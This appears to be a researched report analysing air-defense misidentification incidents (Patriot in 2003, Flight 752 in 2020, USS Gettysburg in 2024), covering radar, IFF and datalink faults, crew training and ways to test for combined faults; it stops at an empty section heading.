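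US Central Command, which ran the war, published its finding on the same day as the British one. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF Board agreed on both points but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its identification procedures. A tester using the British explanation would simulate a failed transponder on an aircraft descending toward an isolated battery, rather than just the failed transponder that the American explanation suggests.

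### Two accounts of the F/A-18

White's jet was one of two F/A-18s near Karbala returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary of Central Command's investigation, released 20 months after the shootdown. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command center, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

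Hawley's account begins ten days earlier. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On April 2 the tactical director at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The two accounts differ on several points.

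| | Central Command, as The Washington Post reported it | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the batteries tracked | The jet itself, which operators mistook for a missile | A false ballistic missile track, later attributed to radar interference |
| The command center's order | Launch two missiles | Bring the launchers to ready |
| How the jet came to be hit | Operators believed that it was the missile | The interceptor's own seeker looked for a missile and found the jet |
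| Discipline | No action warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director |

The difference over discipline may only reflect a recommendation that nobody carried out. The other differences matter more, because a tester would reproduce a misclassified aircraft by changing a label, and a false track by adding an object that does not exist. Central Command's version is official, but its summary did not explain how a jet could be mistaken for a much faster missile. Hawley led the Army's later efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance, and he discussed the shootdowns with the officer who had headed the Army's inquiry. But he wrote 14 years after the event, gave no radar data, and stressed that the views were his own. The system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, and the crews believed it. Radar interference is the best available explanation, but no public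 data confirm it.

The second battery's report made the mistake more convincing. According to Central Command, operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Their reasoning would have been sound if the two batteries' errors had been independent. If each battery mistook one friendly aircraft in a thousand for a missile, both would then mistake the same aircraft only once in a million. But two batteries of the same type, running the same software near the same jet, can make the same error for the same reason, in which case the second report adds very little evidence.

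### How two radars can turn an aircraft into a missile

Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed a way for this to happen. Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longtime critic of Patriot, started from the way a radar measures range. It sends out a pulse, times the echo, and multiplies half that time by the speed of light. If a second, similar radar nearby is operating in the same mode, its pulses also bounce off the aircraft, and the first radar may take one of these echoes for its own. The false range is then too long by

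(c Δt + ΔR) / 2,

where c is the speed of light, Δt is how much later the second radar transmitted, and ΔR is how much farther that radar is from the aircraft. In Postol's example the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so a "ghost" appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft, in the same direction.

The ghost can also be faster than the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 9 kilometers and 250 meters per second, directly away from the radar. In 20 seconds its horizontal distance grows from 5 to 10 kilometers. With a constant delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the ghost drops from an altitude of 22 kilometers to 19, moving at about 470 meters per second. It lies farther out along the same line of sight, so it moves farther than the aircraft as that line tilts downward, much as a flashlight's spot moves faster on a more distant wall.

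If the aircraft flies toward the radar, its ghost climbs instead. For an approaching ghost to descend like a missile, the delay has to change. If it shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04 milliseconds over the same 20 seconds, the ghost approaches at about 700 meters per second and falls at about 240. The two radars' pulses would have to drift steadily relative to each other, but by only 3 microseconds per second. Postol plotted a ghost with the altitude, speed and descent rate of an Iraqi short-range missile, which he assumed a radar would track for 25 seconds. He did not show how often real Patriot radars would have the necessary timing.

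His explanation makes the F/A-18's location less of a coincidence than Hawley thought. If the jet's own echo created the false track, the jet was bound to be in the same direction as the ghost, and an interceptor sent after the ghost might well pass near it. Ordinary correlation would not have removed the ghost, because a separation of 15 kilometers is far outside any reasonable gate. Comparing the positions that the two batteries gave for the ghost might have removed it, because a pulse that reaches one radar late reaches the other early, so the two radars should not place their ghosts at the same point. It is not publicly known whether anyone made that comparison on April 2.

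Other evidence indicates that false missile tracks were common, whatever caused them. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reported that Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had found that they appeared on Patriot radars hundreds of times before and during the invasion. If that figure is even roughly right, false missiles far outnumbered real ones, and crews must have let nearly all the false ones pass. Crews had only unreliable cell phones for checking a track with another battery. According to Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), an internal Army report found that units had not shared their experience with false tracks with each other.

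Patriots had already fired at phantom targets in the 1991 Gulf War, and those targets came from the electronic noise of other American equipment, according to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Such noise can produce a track with no aircraft present. Hawley's phrase "electromagnetic interference" could cover either this noise or Postol's mechanism.

### One battery among 41,000 flights

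The Defense Science Board's public summary identifies three shortfalls, in identification, in shared information and in how Patriot operated. It does not mention ghost tracks. The full report is classified, and the summary warns that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes.

The task force found that Mode IV had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever had the resolve to fix it. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries, the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen. Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements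 were against friendly aircraft.

The task force wrote that the communication links and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that systems such as Patriot, Aegis and radar planes routinely exchange data and correlate their targets. A battery could be "very much alone", with a sometimes weak connection to its battalion headquarters. This description closely fits the Tornado's case, but it fits the F/A-18's less well because the batteries and the command center in that case were in contact and passed the error to one another. A link gives a crew more information, but it can also make a wrong track look better supported if every source on it is another Patriot radar.

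The task force criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation and the Army's training of operators to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. The task force recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

Patriot was automated because crews had little time to respond to missiles. A timeline that Postol reproduced puts the warning time for an Iraqi short-range missile at 30 to 45 seconds. Hawley, who criticizes the automation, accepts that operators could not keep up with a large missile attack by hand. He objects that automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a target. Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft.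 Studies he worked on before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984 suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance told units not to use it. The Army changed its view after using the mode against Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley's warnings the following year had no effect.

### Tests and training before the war

Some prewar tests had shown that Patriot could target friendly aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that the system did so twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites Philip Coyle, who had run the Pentagon's operational test office, as saying that tests in the early 1990s had revealed similar problems. However, no public test had reproduced the particular combination of faults in either shootdown.

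The newest interceptor, the PAC-3, had been through only four operational tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Two of seven PAC-3 missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch. These results show how well the missile could hit its intended targets, but not how often the system would choose a target that it should have left alone.

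Training had a similar gap. The RAF Board found that the crew had completed their training, but that it had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. Hawley writes that the Army's own board criticized "rote drills". He adds that crews trained this way become brittle like the software, handling familiar cases well and strange ones poorly. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice. A short drill in which every missile symbol represents a real missile would teach a crew to trust the symbols, as crews wrongly did in 2003.

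### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force quickly withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and no Patriot fired again during the campaign. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to obtain permission, so the rule largely took Patriot out of combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule was not tested. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

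The equipment changed more slowly. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (December 2004) listed satellite radios that connected battalion command centers to higher headquarters by voice and data, along with software that better identified, classified and correlated aircraft. The Army has not published test results showing how much the software improved these functions. It also called the campaign a success, saying Patriot had destroyed all nine missiles it engaged, while the Defense Science Board counted eight confirmed successes and one probable one. The Army's later networked command system was meant to give batteries tracks from sensors other than their own.

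The RAF's commander asked for every aircraft to check its transponder with a control authority after takeoff, and for a cockpit warning covering every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. The Board also asked for research into how the Tornado's transponder failed, because it had identified a power failure only as the most likely cause.

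Testing and training partly improved. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote in its fiscal year 2005 report that evaluating a Patriot battalion required hardware-in-the-loop simulators, which feed simulated inputs to real equipment, with realistic numbers and types of targets, "including friendly aircraft". By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training substantially, and crews still moved on to other jobs before they became proficient.

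He also reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators faced unscripted situations they had not rehearsed. He did not name the tests. No public source since then shows whether these errors have stopped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still lists Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions.

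## Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian air-defense crew near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 climbing after takeoff for Kyiv, and killed all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the crew, like the isolated Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003, had no outside check on its radar. Iranian investigators concluded that the radar had shown the airliner in the wrong direction because the air-defense vehicle's reference for north was off by more than 100 degrees.

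The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down the airliner with a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own search radar, tracking radar and missiles. It has a crew of three or four and can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometers away, at altitudes up to 6 kilometers. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected a counterattack. The Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, later said the air-defense network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner.

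### Iran's account

Iran published its first detailed sequence of events in July 2020, in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's factual report *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020). The final report followed in March 2021. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) presents Iran's claims alongside a Canadian forensic team's analysis.

According to the final report, the crew moved the vehicle 100 meters at 04:54 local time and did not realign its system with north. The vehicle then stayed on standby until 06:07. The airliner took off at 06:12, almost an hour late because the airline had unloaded baggage to meet a weight limit. The operator detected the airliner at 06:13:56 and took it for a threat. At 06:14:19 he reported it to a coordination center, but the message never arrived. He fired 20 seconds later without permission, although his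 orders were to hold fire if he could not reach the center. The first warhead exploded near the aircraft at 06:14:56. He fired again at 06:15:09, and the airliner crashed at 06:18:23.

The two Iranian reports give times that differ by two or three seconds, within the investigators' stated three-second tolerance. Security-camera footage shows two launches about 30 seconds apart, which matches the reported times. Hajizadeh's claim that the operator had 10 seconds to decide fits less well with the 43 seconds between detection and launch. The footage doesn't show what happened inside the vehicle, and Iran's account is the only evidence outsiders have for the heading error and the lost message.

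### How a heading offset rotates the picture

A radar measures a target's direction relative to its own vehicle. To place the target on a map, the software adds the vehicle's heading. If the stored heading is wrong by an angle δ, a target at range R, on bearing θ and course χ, appears as

(R, θ, χ) → (R, θ + δ, χ + δ).

Every track rotates around the vehicle by the same angle δ, but the tracks' ranges, speeds, altitudes and rates of climb stay correct. An aircraft at range R appears 2R sin(δ/2) from its true position, so with an offset of 107 degrees, an aircraft 10 kilometers away appears 16 kilometers from where it is.

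The July 2020 report attributed the offset to a change in the vehicle's heading during the move. Such an offset would occur if the vehicle turned 107 degrees to the left while its software kept the old heading. The 100-meter move itself would have little effect, because it changes the bearing of an aircraft 10 kilometers away by at most 0.6 degrees.

The figures in the July report allow a check:

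| | True value | Rotated by 107° | Displayed, according to Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the vehicle | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) | 250° |
| Course | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) | 52° |
| Angle between the course and a direct line to the vehicle | 14° | 14° | 18° |

The bearing agrees exactly, but the course is off by 4 degrees. A pure rotation cannot change the angle in the last row, so either someone made an error or the radar estimated the course imprecisely. The difference is too small to affect the explanation. The final report revised the offset to 105 degrees, which would put the airliner at 248 degrees on a course of 54. The defense publisher Janes (2020) mistakenly wrote that the crew thought the airliner was approaching from 52 degrees, which was actually the direction it seemed to be flying.

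The airliner was approaching the vehicle, which stood west of Tehran near the departure path. Had it held its course, it would have passed to one side at a distance equal to 24 percent of its range at detection. A heading error can't make a receding aircraft appear to approach, because it doesn't change the measured range. The error made an aircraft that had just left Tehran's airport appear to be flying toward the city from the direction of Iraq.

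The error in north would not have made the missiles miss. The Tor-M1 tracks its target and steers its missile by radio from the same vehicle, so the error rotates the measured directions of both by the same angle and cancels out. The crew could hit an aircraft while being wrong about its compass direction, and nothing in the engagement would have alerted them to the mistake.

### Why the operator might still have recognized an airliner

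The display should still have shown some evidence that the target was not a cruise missile. Experts consulted by the Canadian team said the misalignment should not have affected how the operator saw the aircraft's airspeed or climb. But operators' main screens on such systems typically show an unidentified object only as an icon, and the team did not know how precisely this vehicle measured altitude.

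The airliner's transponder was working, and civilian controllers were receiving its replies. The Canadian team could not establish whether the Tor-M1 could interrogate the transponder. Russian friend-or-foe equipment may use a different frequency band from civilian transponders, in which case the lack of a reply would not have helped the operator identify the aircraft. Some Tor-M1s also have a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark, though light near the horizon could have interfered.

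Global Affairs Canada also says the operator may have been watching an assigned sector. With the reported misalignment, a sector that appeared to face Iraq would have covered the airport's departures, and he may have focused on whatever appeared in it. This would help explain the mistake, but Iran has not disclosed whether he had such a sector or how he classified the target. The misalignment explains the wrong direction much better than it explains why a climbing airliner was judged to be a missile.

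### What Canada and Ukraine disputed

The Canadian team accepted part of the Iranian explanation. It judged a misalignment likely and consistent with the vehicle's specifications, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. Its main complaint was that Iran had supported few of its claims with evidence and had put nearly all the blame on one operator. Iran's investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their scope. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected, but it had little power to examine that conduct itself. According to the board's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002*, its role was to appoint an expert who would receive factual information and monitor the investigation.

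The team doubted that a 100-meter move could have caused the error, because a Tor-M1 would probably drive that distance under its own power, and such systems do not typically need recalibration after driving. Transport by trailer with the power off was a more plausible cause, since the system can lose its orientation and the crew must realign it at startup. In that case, the error could date from the vehicle's arrival around midnight.

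Other airliners had taken the same route before Flight 752. Nine flights left the airport earlier that night, four of them after 04:54. If the vehicle was on standby with its radar off until 06:07, Flight 752 was the first departure the crew could have seen on radar after the move. The Canadian team thought standby was implausible for a unit on the highest alert. It concluded that the crew had probably tracked earlier departures and discussed them with its command, which should have noticed that their reported positions were wrong.

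The objection to standby is reasonable, but it is an inference from the alert level, and the team drew partly on classified information that readers cannot check. The claim about command also assumes that the vehicle was part of a larger network. The team could not confirm this, and Janes published a picture of an Iranian Tor-M1 that, judging by satellite imagery, was operating independently in October 2019. Canada's version also doesn't fully explain why the crew fired. If four earlier airliners had appeared from the same wrong direction and the crew held fire each time, something other than the heading must have been different for the fifth.

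The lost message is an obvious candidate but is poorly documented. The Canadian team could not confirm that the operator sent it. The team found no evidence of jamming and thought an overloaded network or command post was more likely. An overload should have affected other missile units too, but Iran has not reported that it did.

Ukraine objected to a different part of the final report, which suggested that the airline should have followed events on social media and reassessed the risk. An American aviation notice had warned US carriers about Iranian airspace that night, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. According to Global Affairs Canada, Ukraine replied that the notice "should not and could not have been included" in the crew's briefing. Iran had issued no warning of its own for the area around Tehran. Its only safeguard for departing flights was to require military clearance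 before engine start, which Flight 752 received at about 05:55. Iran has not established whether anyone told the missile crew about this clearance.

Journalists and residents also photographed bulldozers at the crash site, and SooToday, a Canadian news site, reported that Iran had blocked Canadian and Ukrainian investigators from doing a full analysis there. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims (2023) criticized the delay in analyzing the flight recorders. These failures damaged the investigation, but neither the wreckage nor the airliner's recorders could show which direction the missile vehicle's software had treated as north. The vehicle's own recorders might, but Iran has not given outsiders access to them.

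### What a linked second sensor would have revealed

Civilian radar was tracking the airliner's position correctly, and the aircraft was broadcasting its position over ADS-B, which nearby receivers can pick up. If the missile crew had received either source over a data link, its display would have shown the airliner to the southeast, at the same range and speed as the unknown target to the southwest.

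The software would probably not have merged the two tracks, because 16 kilometers is far outside any sensible gate. A hurried operator might then have concluded that he was looking at two aircraft, an airliner and a missile. The best clue would have been that the linked track showed an airliner within range of his radar, at a point where the radar detected nothing. A second aircraft would have made the cause clearer, because a heading error shifts every aircraft's radar position by the same angle, a pattern that separate aircraft would not have to follow.

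Automatic gridlock could also miss a gross error, because with an offset of 105 degrees the correct pairs of tracks fail the gate and the procedure may find nothing to compare. Software could avoid this by matching tracks on range from the vehicle, altitude and speed, which rotation doesn't change, and then solving for the angle that aligns the bearings.

A spoken report would have helped less than a shared air picture. Janes suggested that the coordination center, which had cleared the flight, might have noticed the alignment error if the operator's message had arrived. That is possible, but the center would have heard about an unknown target in the southwest, where its own picture presumably showed nothing. An empty picture would not have ruled out a low-flying cruise missile, which distant radars can miss. To find the error, someone would have had to notice within 20 seconds that the target's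 range and speed matched those of an airliner in another direction. The center could still have refused permission to fire.

### Testing a heading offset together with a lost link

Each fault is much less dangerous alone. If the link is lost but the heading is correct, the airliner appears on the normal departure path, where a crew expects airliners. If the heading is wrong but the link works, the linked tracks don't match the radar's. When both faults occur together, the crew sees an unidentified target approaching from a hostile direction and has no other track to check it against. Tests that inject one fault at a time would never produce this situation.

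The size of the offset should also vary, because small and large errors affect the system differently. The distances below are for an aircraft 10 kilometers away.

| Heading offset | Displacement | Likely effect while the link works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.09 km | The local and linked tracks merge, and alignment software should remove the offset. |
| 5° | 0.9 km | The tracks may still merge, but an airliner may appear outside its marked lane. |
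| 30° | 5.2 km | The tracks stay separate, and one aircraft may appear close to another's true position. |
| 105° | 15.9 km | Departing airliners appear to come from a place with no airport. |
| 180° | 20 km | Traffic appears on the opposite side of the vehicle. |

With the position errors from the earlier worked example, the tracks would stop merging at an offset of about 14 degrees. Trials on both sides of that point are worth running, since an offset just below it may go unnoticed for hours. At each offset, testers should run the same traffic with the link working, with an outage that the system reports, and with a single message lost without the sender being told. Iran's account describes the last case. A crew that believes its message got through may interpret silence differently from one that knows the link is down.

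The simulation has to apply the offset to the vehicle's heading reference, so that it shifts every local track and every report the vehicle sends. If testers rotate only the target, the simulated missile will fly to the wrong place and miss, and the test will make a fatal error look harmless. They also need to place the launcher under the departure path, because an airliner flying away from it will never look like an incoming threat.

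In one set of runs, several airliners should depart before the critical flight with the offset already present, so that the crew and its command have a chance to notice it. In another set, the radar should come on only minutes before the critical flight, as Iran claims it did. Some runs should include a real cruise missile from the southwest, because otherwise a system that never fires would pass.

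## USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18s, 2024

Early on December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18F fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. Unlike the crew that shot down Flight 752, which by Iran's account had nothing to check its radar against, the Gettysburg's crew had several ways to recognize a friendly jet, but most were working badly.

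Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg carried Aegis. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was the first cruiser of its class to receive a modernization that upgraded its air defenses. The Vincennes crew misread a correct computer track in 1988, whereas the Gettysburg's consoles showed the jets as unknown contacts in 2024.

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the 152-page investigation. The Navy released it on December 4, 2025, with many of its conclusions redacted. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official causes in one sentence, which mentions training, teamwork and cohesion but not equipment. The investigators and the Navy officials who briefed reporters also described many equipment faults.

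### The night of December 21

The Truman's strike group had been in the Red Sea for a week. The Gettysburg, which directed the group's air defense, had joined it there only on December 18. Air Force Times reconstructs the night from the investigation, giving times in Greenwich Mean Time, three hours behind local time. At about 17:00 the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Link 16 went down about an hour later and came back just after 21:00.

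The Houthis responded sooner than the cruiser's crew had expected, and the group spent several hours defending itself, Fabey reported in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. A US official told TWZ that the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*), and there were reports of more drones in the air. Commanders reassigned some strike jets to air defense. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it.

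As the defending jets headed back to the carrier, the watch in the cruiser's combat information center was changing and a helicopter was landing on the ship. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. People aboard the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The first jet was a tanker, and its crew thought the missile was chasing a drone until the missile turned toward them. The second jet had recently refueled from the tanker and was about a minute behind it. Its pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, then saw the second missile's motor burn out. That missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

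At 23:25 the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly aircraft, where the group had been tracking a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the strike group's admiral, ordered a cease-fire.

### The state of each data source

The cruiser had several ways to identify a friendly aircraft. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment could interrogate the aircraft in Mode V, which sends an encrypted query that only friendly units can answer. Aircraft on Link 16 transmit their position and identity in messages called precise participant location and identification (PPLI). The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a separate network, shares radar measurements between ships and aircraft so that each can compute the same track. The ship's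 main radar, the SPY-1, and a carrier-based radar plane, the E-2D Hawkeye, could follow a jet from the moment it was identified until it landed.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators at length on this equipment. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published months before the Navy released its findings, is an unofficial account by Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers. Eyer relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story.

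| Data source | Condition | What the crew knew |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Down for about three hours that evening, with numerous other losses in the preceding days and hours | Watchstanders believed it was working. |
| PPLI messages | Investigators listed a PPLI fault among the ship's deficiencies. | Not established. Eyer says nobody had told the ship about the software fault responsible. |
| IFF | Intermittent faults of several kinds | Several watchstanders knew of frequent faults, but those on duty did not know the system was failing. |
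| CEC | Investigators recorded IFF data that did not correlate with it. Eyer says it was down. | Eyer says the ship knew and did not report it. |
| SPY-1 radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the firing | The ship had reduced it deliberately for the helicopter. |
| E-2D radar | Malfunctioning | Not established |

The long Link 16 outage cannot by itself explain the shootdown, because it ended more than two hours before the first launch. The link may have dropped again, or it may have been up while the jets' own messages were missing. An operator has a fair chance of noticing an outage, because reports from every aircraft stop at once. If the link is up and only one jet's reports are missing, that jet looks on the console like an aircraft outside the network.

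Eyer had heard two explanations for the missing messages. One was that the downed jet was not transmitting on Link 16, and the other was that PPLI messages were getting stuck in the cruiser's command software. These are hard to reconcile, because if the jet sent nothing, there was no message to get stuck. The investigators counted the PPLI problem among the ship's own deficiencies, which favors the second explanation.

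Watchstanders described IFF faults in which old replies stayed on the display, Mode V replies did not appear, or replies failed to correlate with CEC. According to The Washington Times (2025), the operators who had just come on watch did not know about the malfunction. It is unclear whether the previous team knew and failed to tell them, or nobody had noticed that the IFF system was failing again.

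A crew that doesn't know its IFF system is faulty can overestimate the chance that a contact is hostile. Suppose one in ten contacts approaching the carrier is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. If a working IFF system registers replies from 98% of friendly aircraft, a contact with no reply is a missile about 85% of the time, since 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.85. If the system misses half of the friendly replies, the figure falls to 18%. The display looks the same in both cases, so a crew unaware of the fault will assume the higher figure. The Gettysburg's crew also thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which would make any contact without a reply look hostile.

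The evidence on CEC is thinner. Eyer's claim that a working network would have identified the jet independently and prevented the shootdown is probably too strong. Investigators recorded, among other faults, that IFF data was not correlating with CEC, and a shared track without a friendly reply does not identify the aircraft. TWZ also quotes a list of the ship's deficiencies that includes "CDEC", which may refer to the same network. A Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online reports that early in the deployment the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core interoperability system. The problems affected track reporting, identification, mutual tracking and weapons coordination.

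The reduced radar coverage was a normal precaution. A cruiser shuts down much of its radar while a helicopter lands because the beam could harm the helicopter. The E-2D overhead might have covered the gap, but it was having radar trouble at the same time.

### How the jets lost their identity

According to the official account, the cruiser was tracking the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly" when it fired. Eyer gives the only public account of what happened before that. He writes that at least one operator received a valid Mode V reply from the jet that the cruiser later shot down. The ship then reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. When the radar detected the jet again, an operator identified it as a "Vampire", the Navy's code word for an incoming anti-ship missile. The investigators confirmed the helicopter landing and the reduced coverage, but the earlier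 friendly reply rests on Eyer's sources.

If he is right, this was a broken track, and the jet's identity was lost with it. A short gap could have been enough. If a jet flying at 300 knots, or five miles a minute, turns 20 degrees just after the radar loses it, a minute later it is 1.7 miles from where the software predicts, outside the 1.3-mile gate in the earlier worked example. After five minutes it is almost nine miles from the predicted position. Tracking software can widen its gate as a lost track ages, but a wider gate is more likely to take in other aircraft.

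The new track would have appeared close to the ships, with no history or identity, heading for the carrier, much like a low-flying missile coming over the horizon. Its speed should have suggested that it was not a missile, because a jet preparing to land on a carrier flies much more slowly than most anti-ship cruise missiles. Determining whether the console showed the correct speed and altitude would require the recorded data, and the Navy redacted much of the report.

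The IFF equipment was also supposed to provide a last check. According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode V challenge before any launch and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. Since the ship fired twice, the weapon system evidently had no valid reply from either jet. This check protects a friendly aircraft only if the equipment receives the reply and attaches it to the right track. Otherwise, the system treats the aircraft like one that cannot answer. A ship could guard against this by first checking that it receives replies from aircraft it knows are friendly, such as its own helicopter.

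Other people in the strike group had identified the jet correctly. Eyer says an operator on the cruiser recognized it from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the command software. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but did not persist. The legal officer's blue tracks at 23:25 mean that at least one display in the group showed friendly aircraft. It is unclear whether that display had been right all along or had just changed.

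### Crew errors and equipment faults

The Navy put most of the blame on people. In its release, it cited a lack of integrated training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for challenging a mistake until someone corrects it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed Hodges most heavily and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

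The finding on training is well supported. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) adds that the Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because there were too few refueling ships on the East Coast. The cruiser had no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would return. A better understanding of the plan might have corrected their belief that everyone had landed, even with the same equipment faults.

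The investigators also found that the strike group's watchstanders had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to provide backup, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They concluded that the group's admiral should have stopped the second shot. He had authority by negation, meaning the cruiser could fire unless he or his staff objected. But the second launch came within about a minute of the first, and in that time somebody had to connect the radio call, the blue tracks and the missile. The finding about the watchstanders is more convincing for the first shot, since the jets had been approaching for longer.

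Hodges's responsibility is harder to judge. The investigators wrote that he could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his watch team's lack of proficiency. He had reason to be suspicious because the IFF and Link 16 problems had gone on for weeks. But the people advising him that night did not know the IFF system was failing, and crews had not properly reported the faults up the chain of command. The Navy replaced him in January 2025. The Washington Times reported this came at the end of a standard two-year tour, and officials would not say what disciplinary action they had taken.

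Eyer agrees that much of the fault lay with the ship, but he gives more weight to software. In his account, the Navy rushed the cruiser's command and decision program into service with faults it did not disclose to the crew. PPLI messages, electronic-warfare reports and Mode V replies could get stuck in the program, and each could have shown that the jet was friendly.

Navy officials later confirmed part of this. One surface warfare officer told reporters that the IFF interoperability problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has tested its ships' combat systems together since 1998, so the problem either went undetected in that testing or came with later software. The officials did not confirm that the program had been rushed or that CEC was down. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the event is inconsistent with the officials' remarks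 and with its own list of malfunctions.

Both explanations can be true, because the launch depended on more than one failure. A working Mode V check would have blocked it, and a watch team that knew the check was unreliable would have had reason to wait. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, came closest to this view in his endorsement of the report, where he wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group from its equipment and its crews' proficiency.

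Officials said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown, including the IFF fault. The Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center, which trains crews in tactics, led 15 new training initiatives. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is to add lessons from such mishaps to training, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of commands. An official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything. Officials did not describe any test of the corrected software with several sources degraded at once.

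### Testing partial faults during a change of watch

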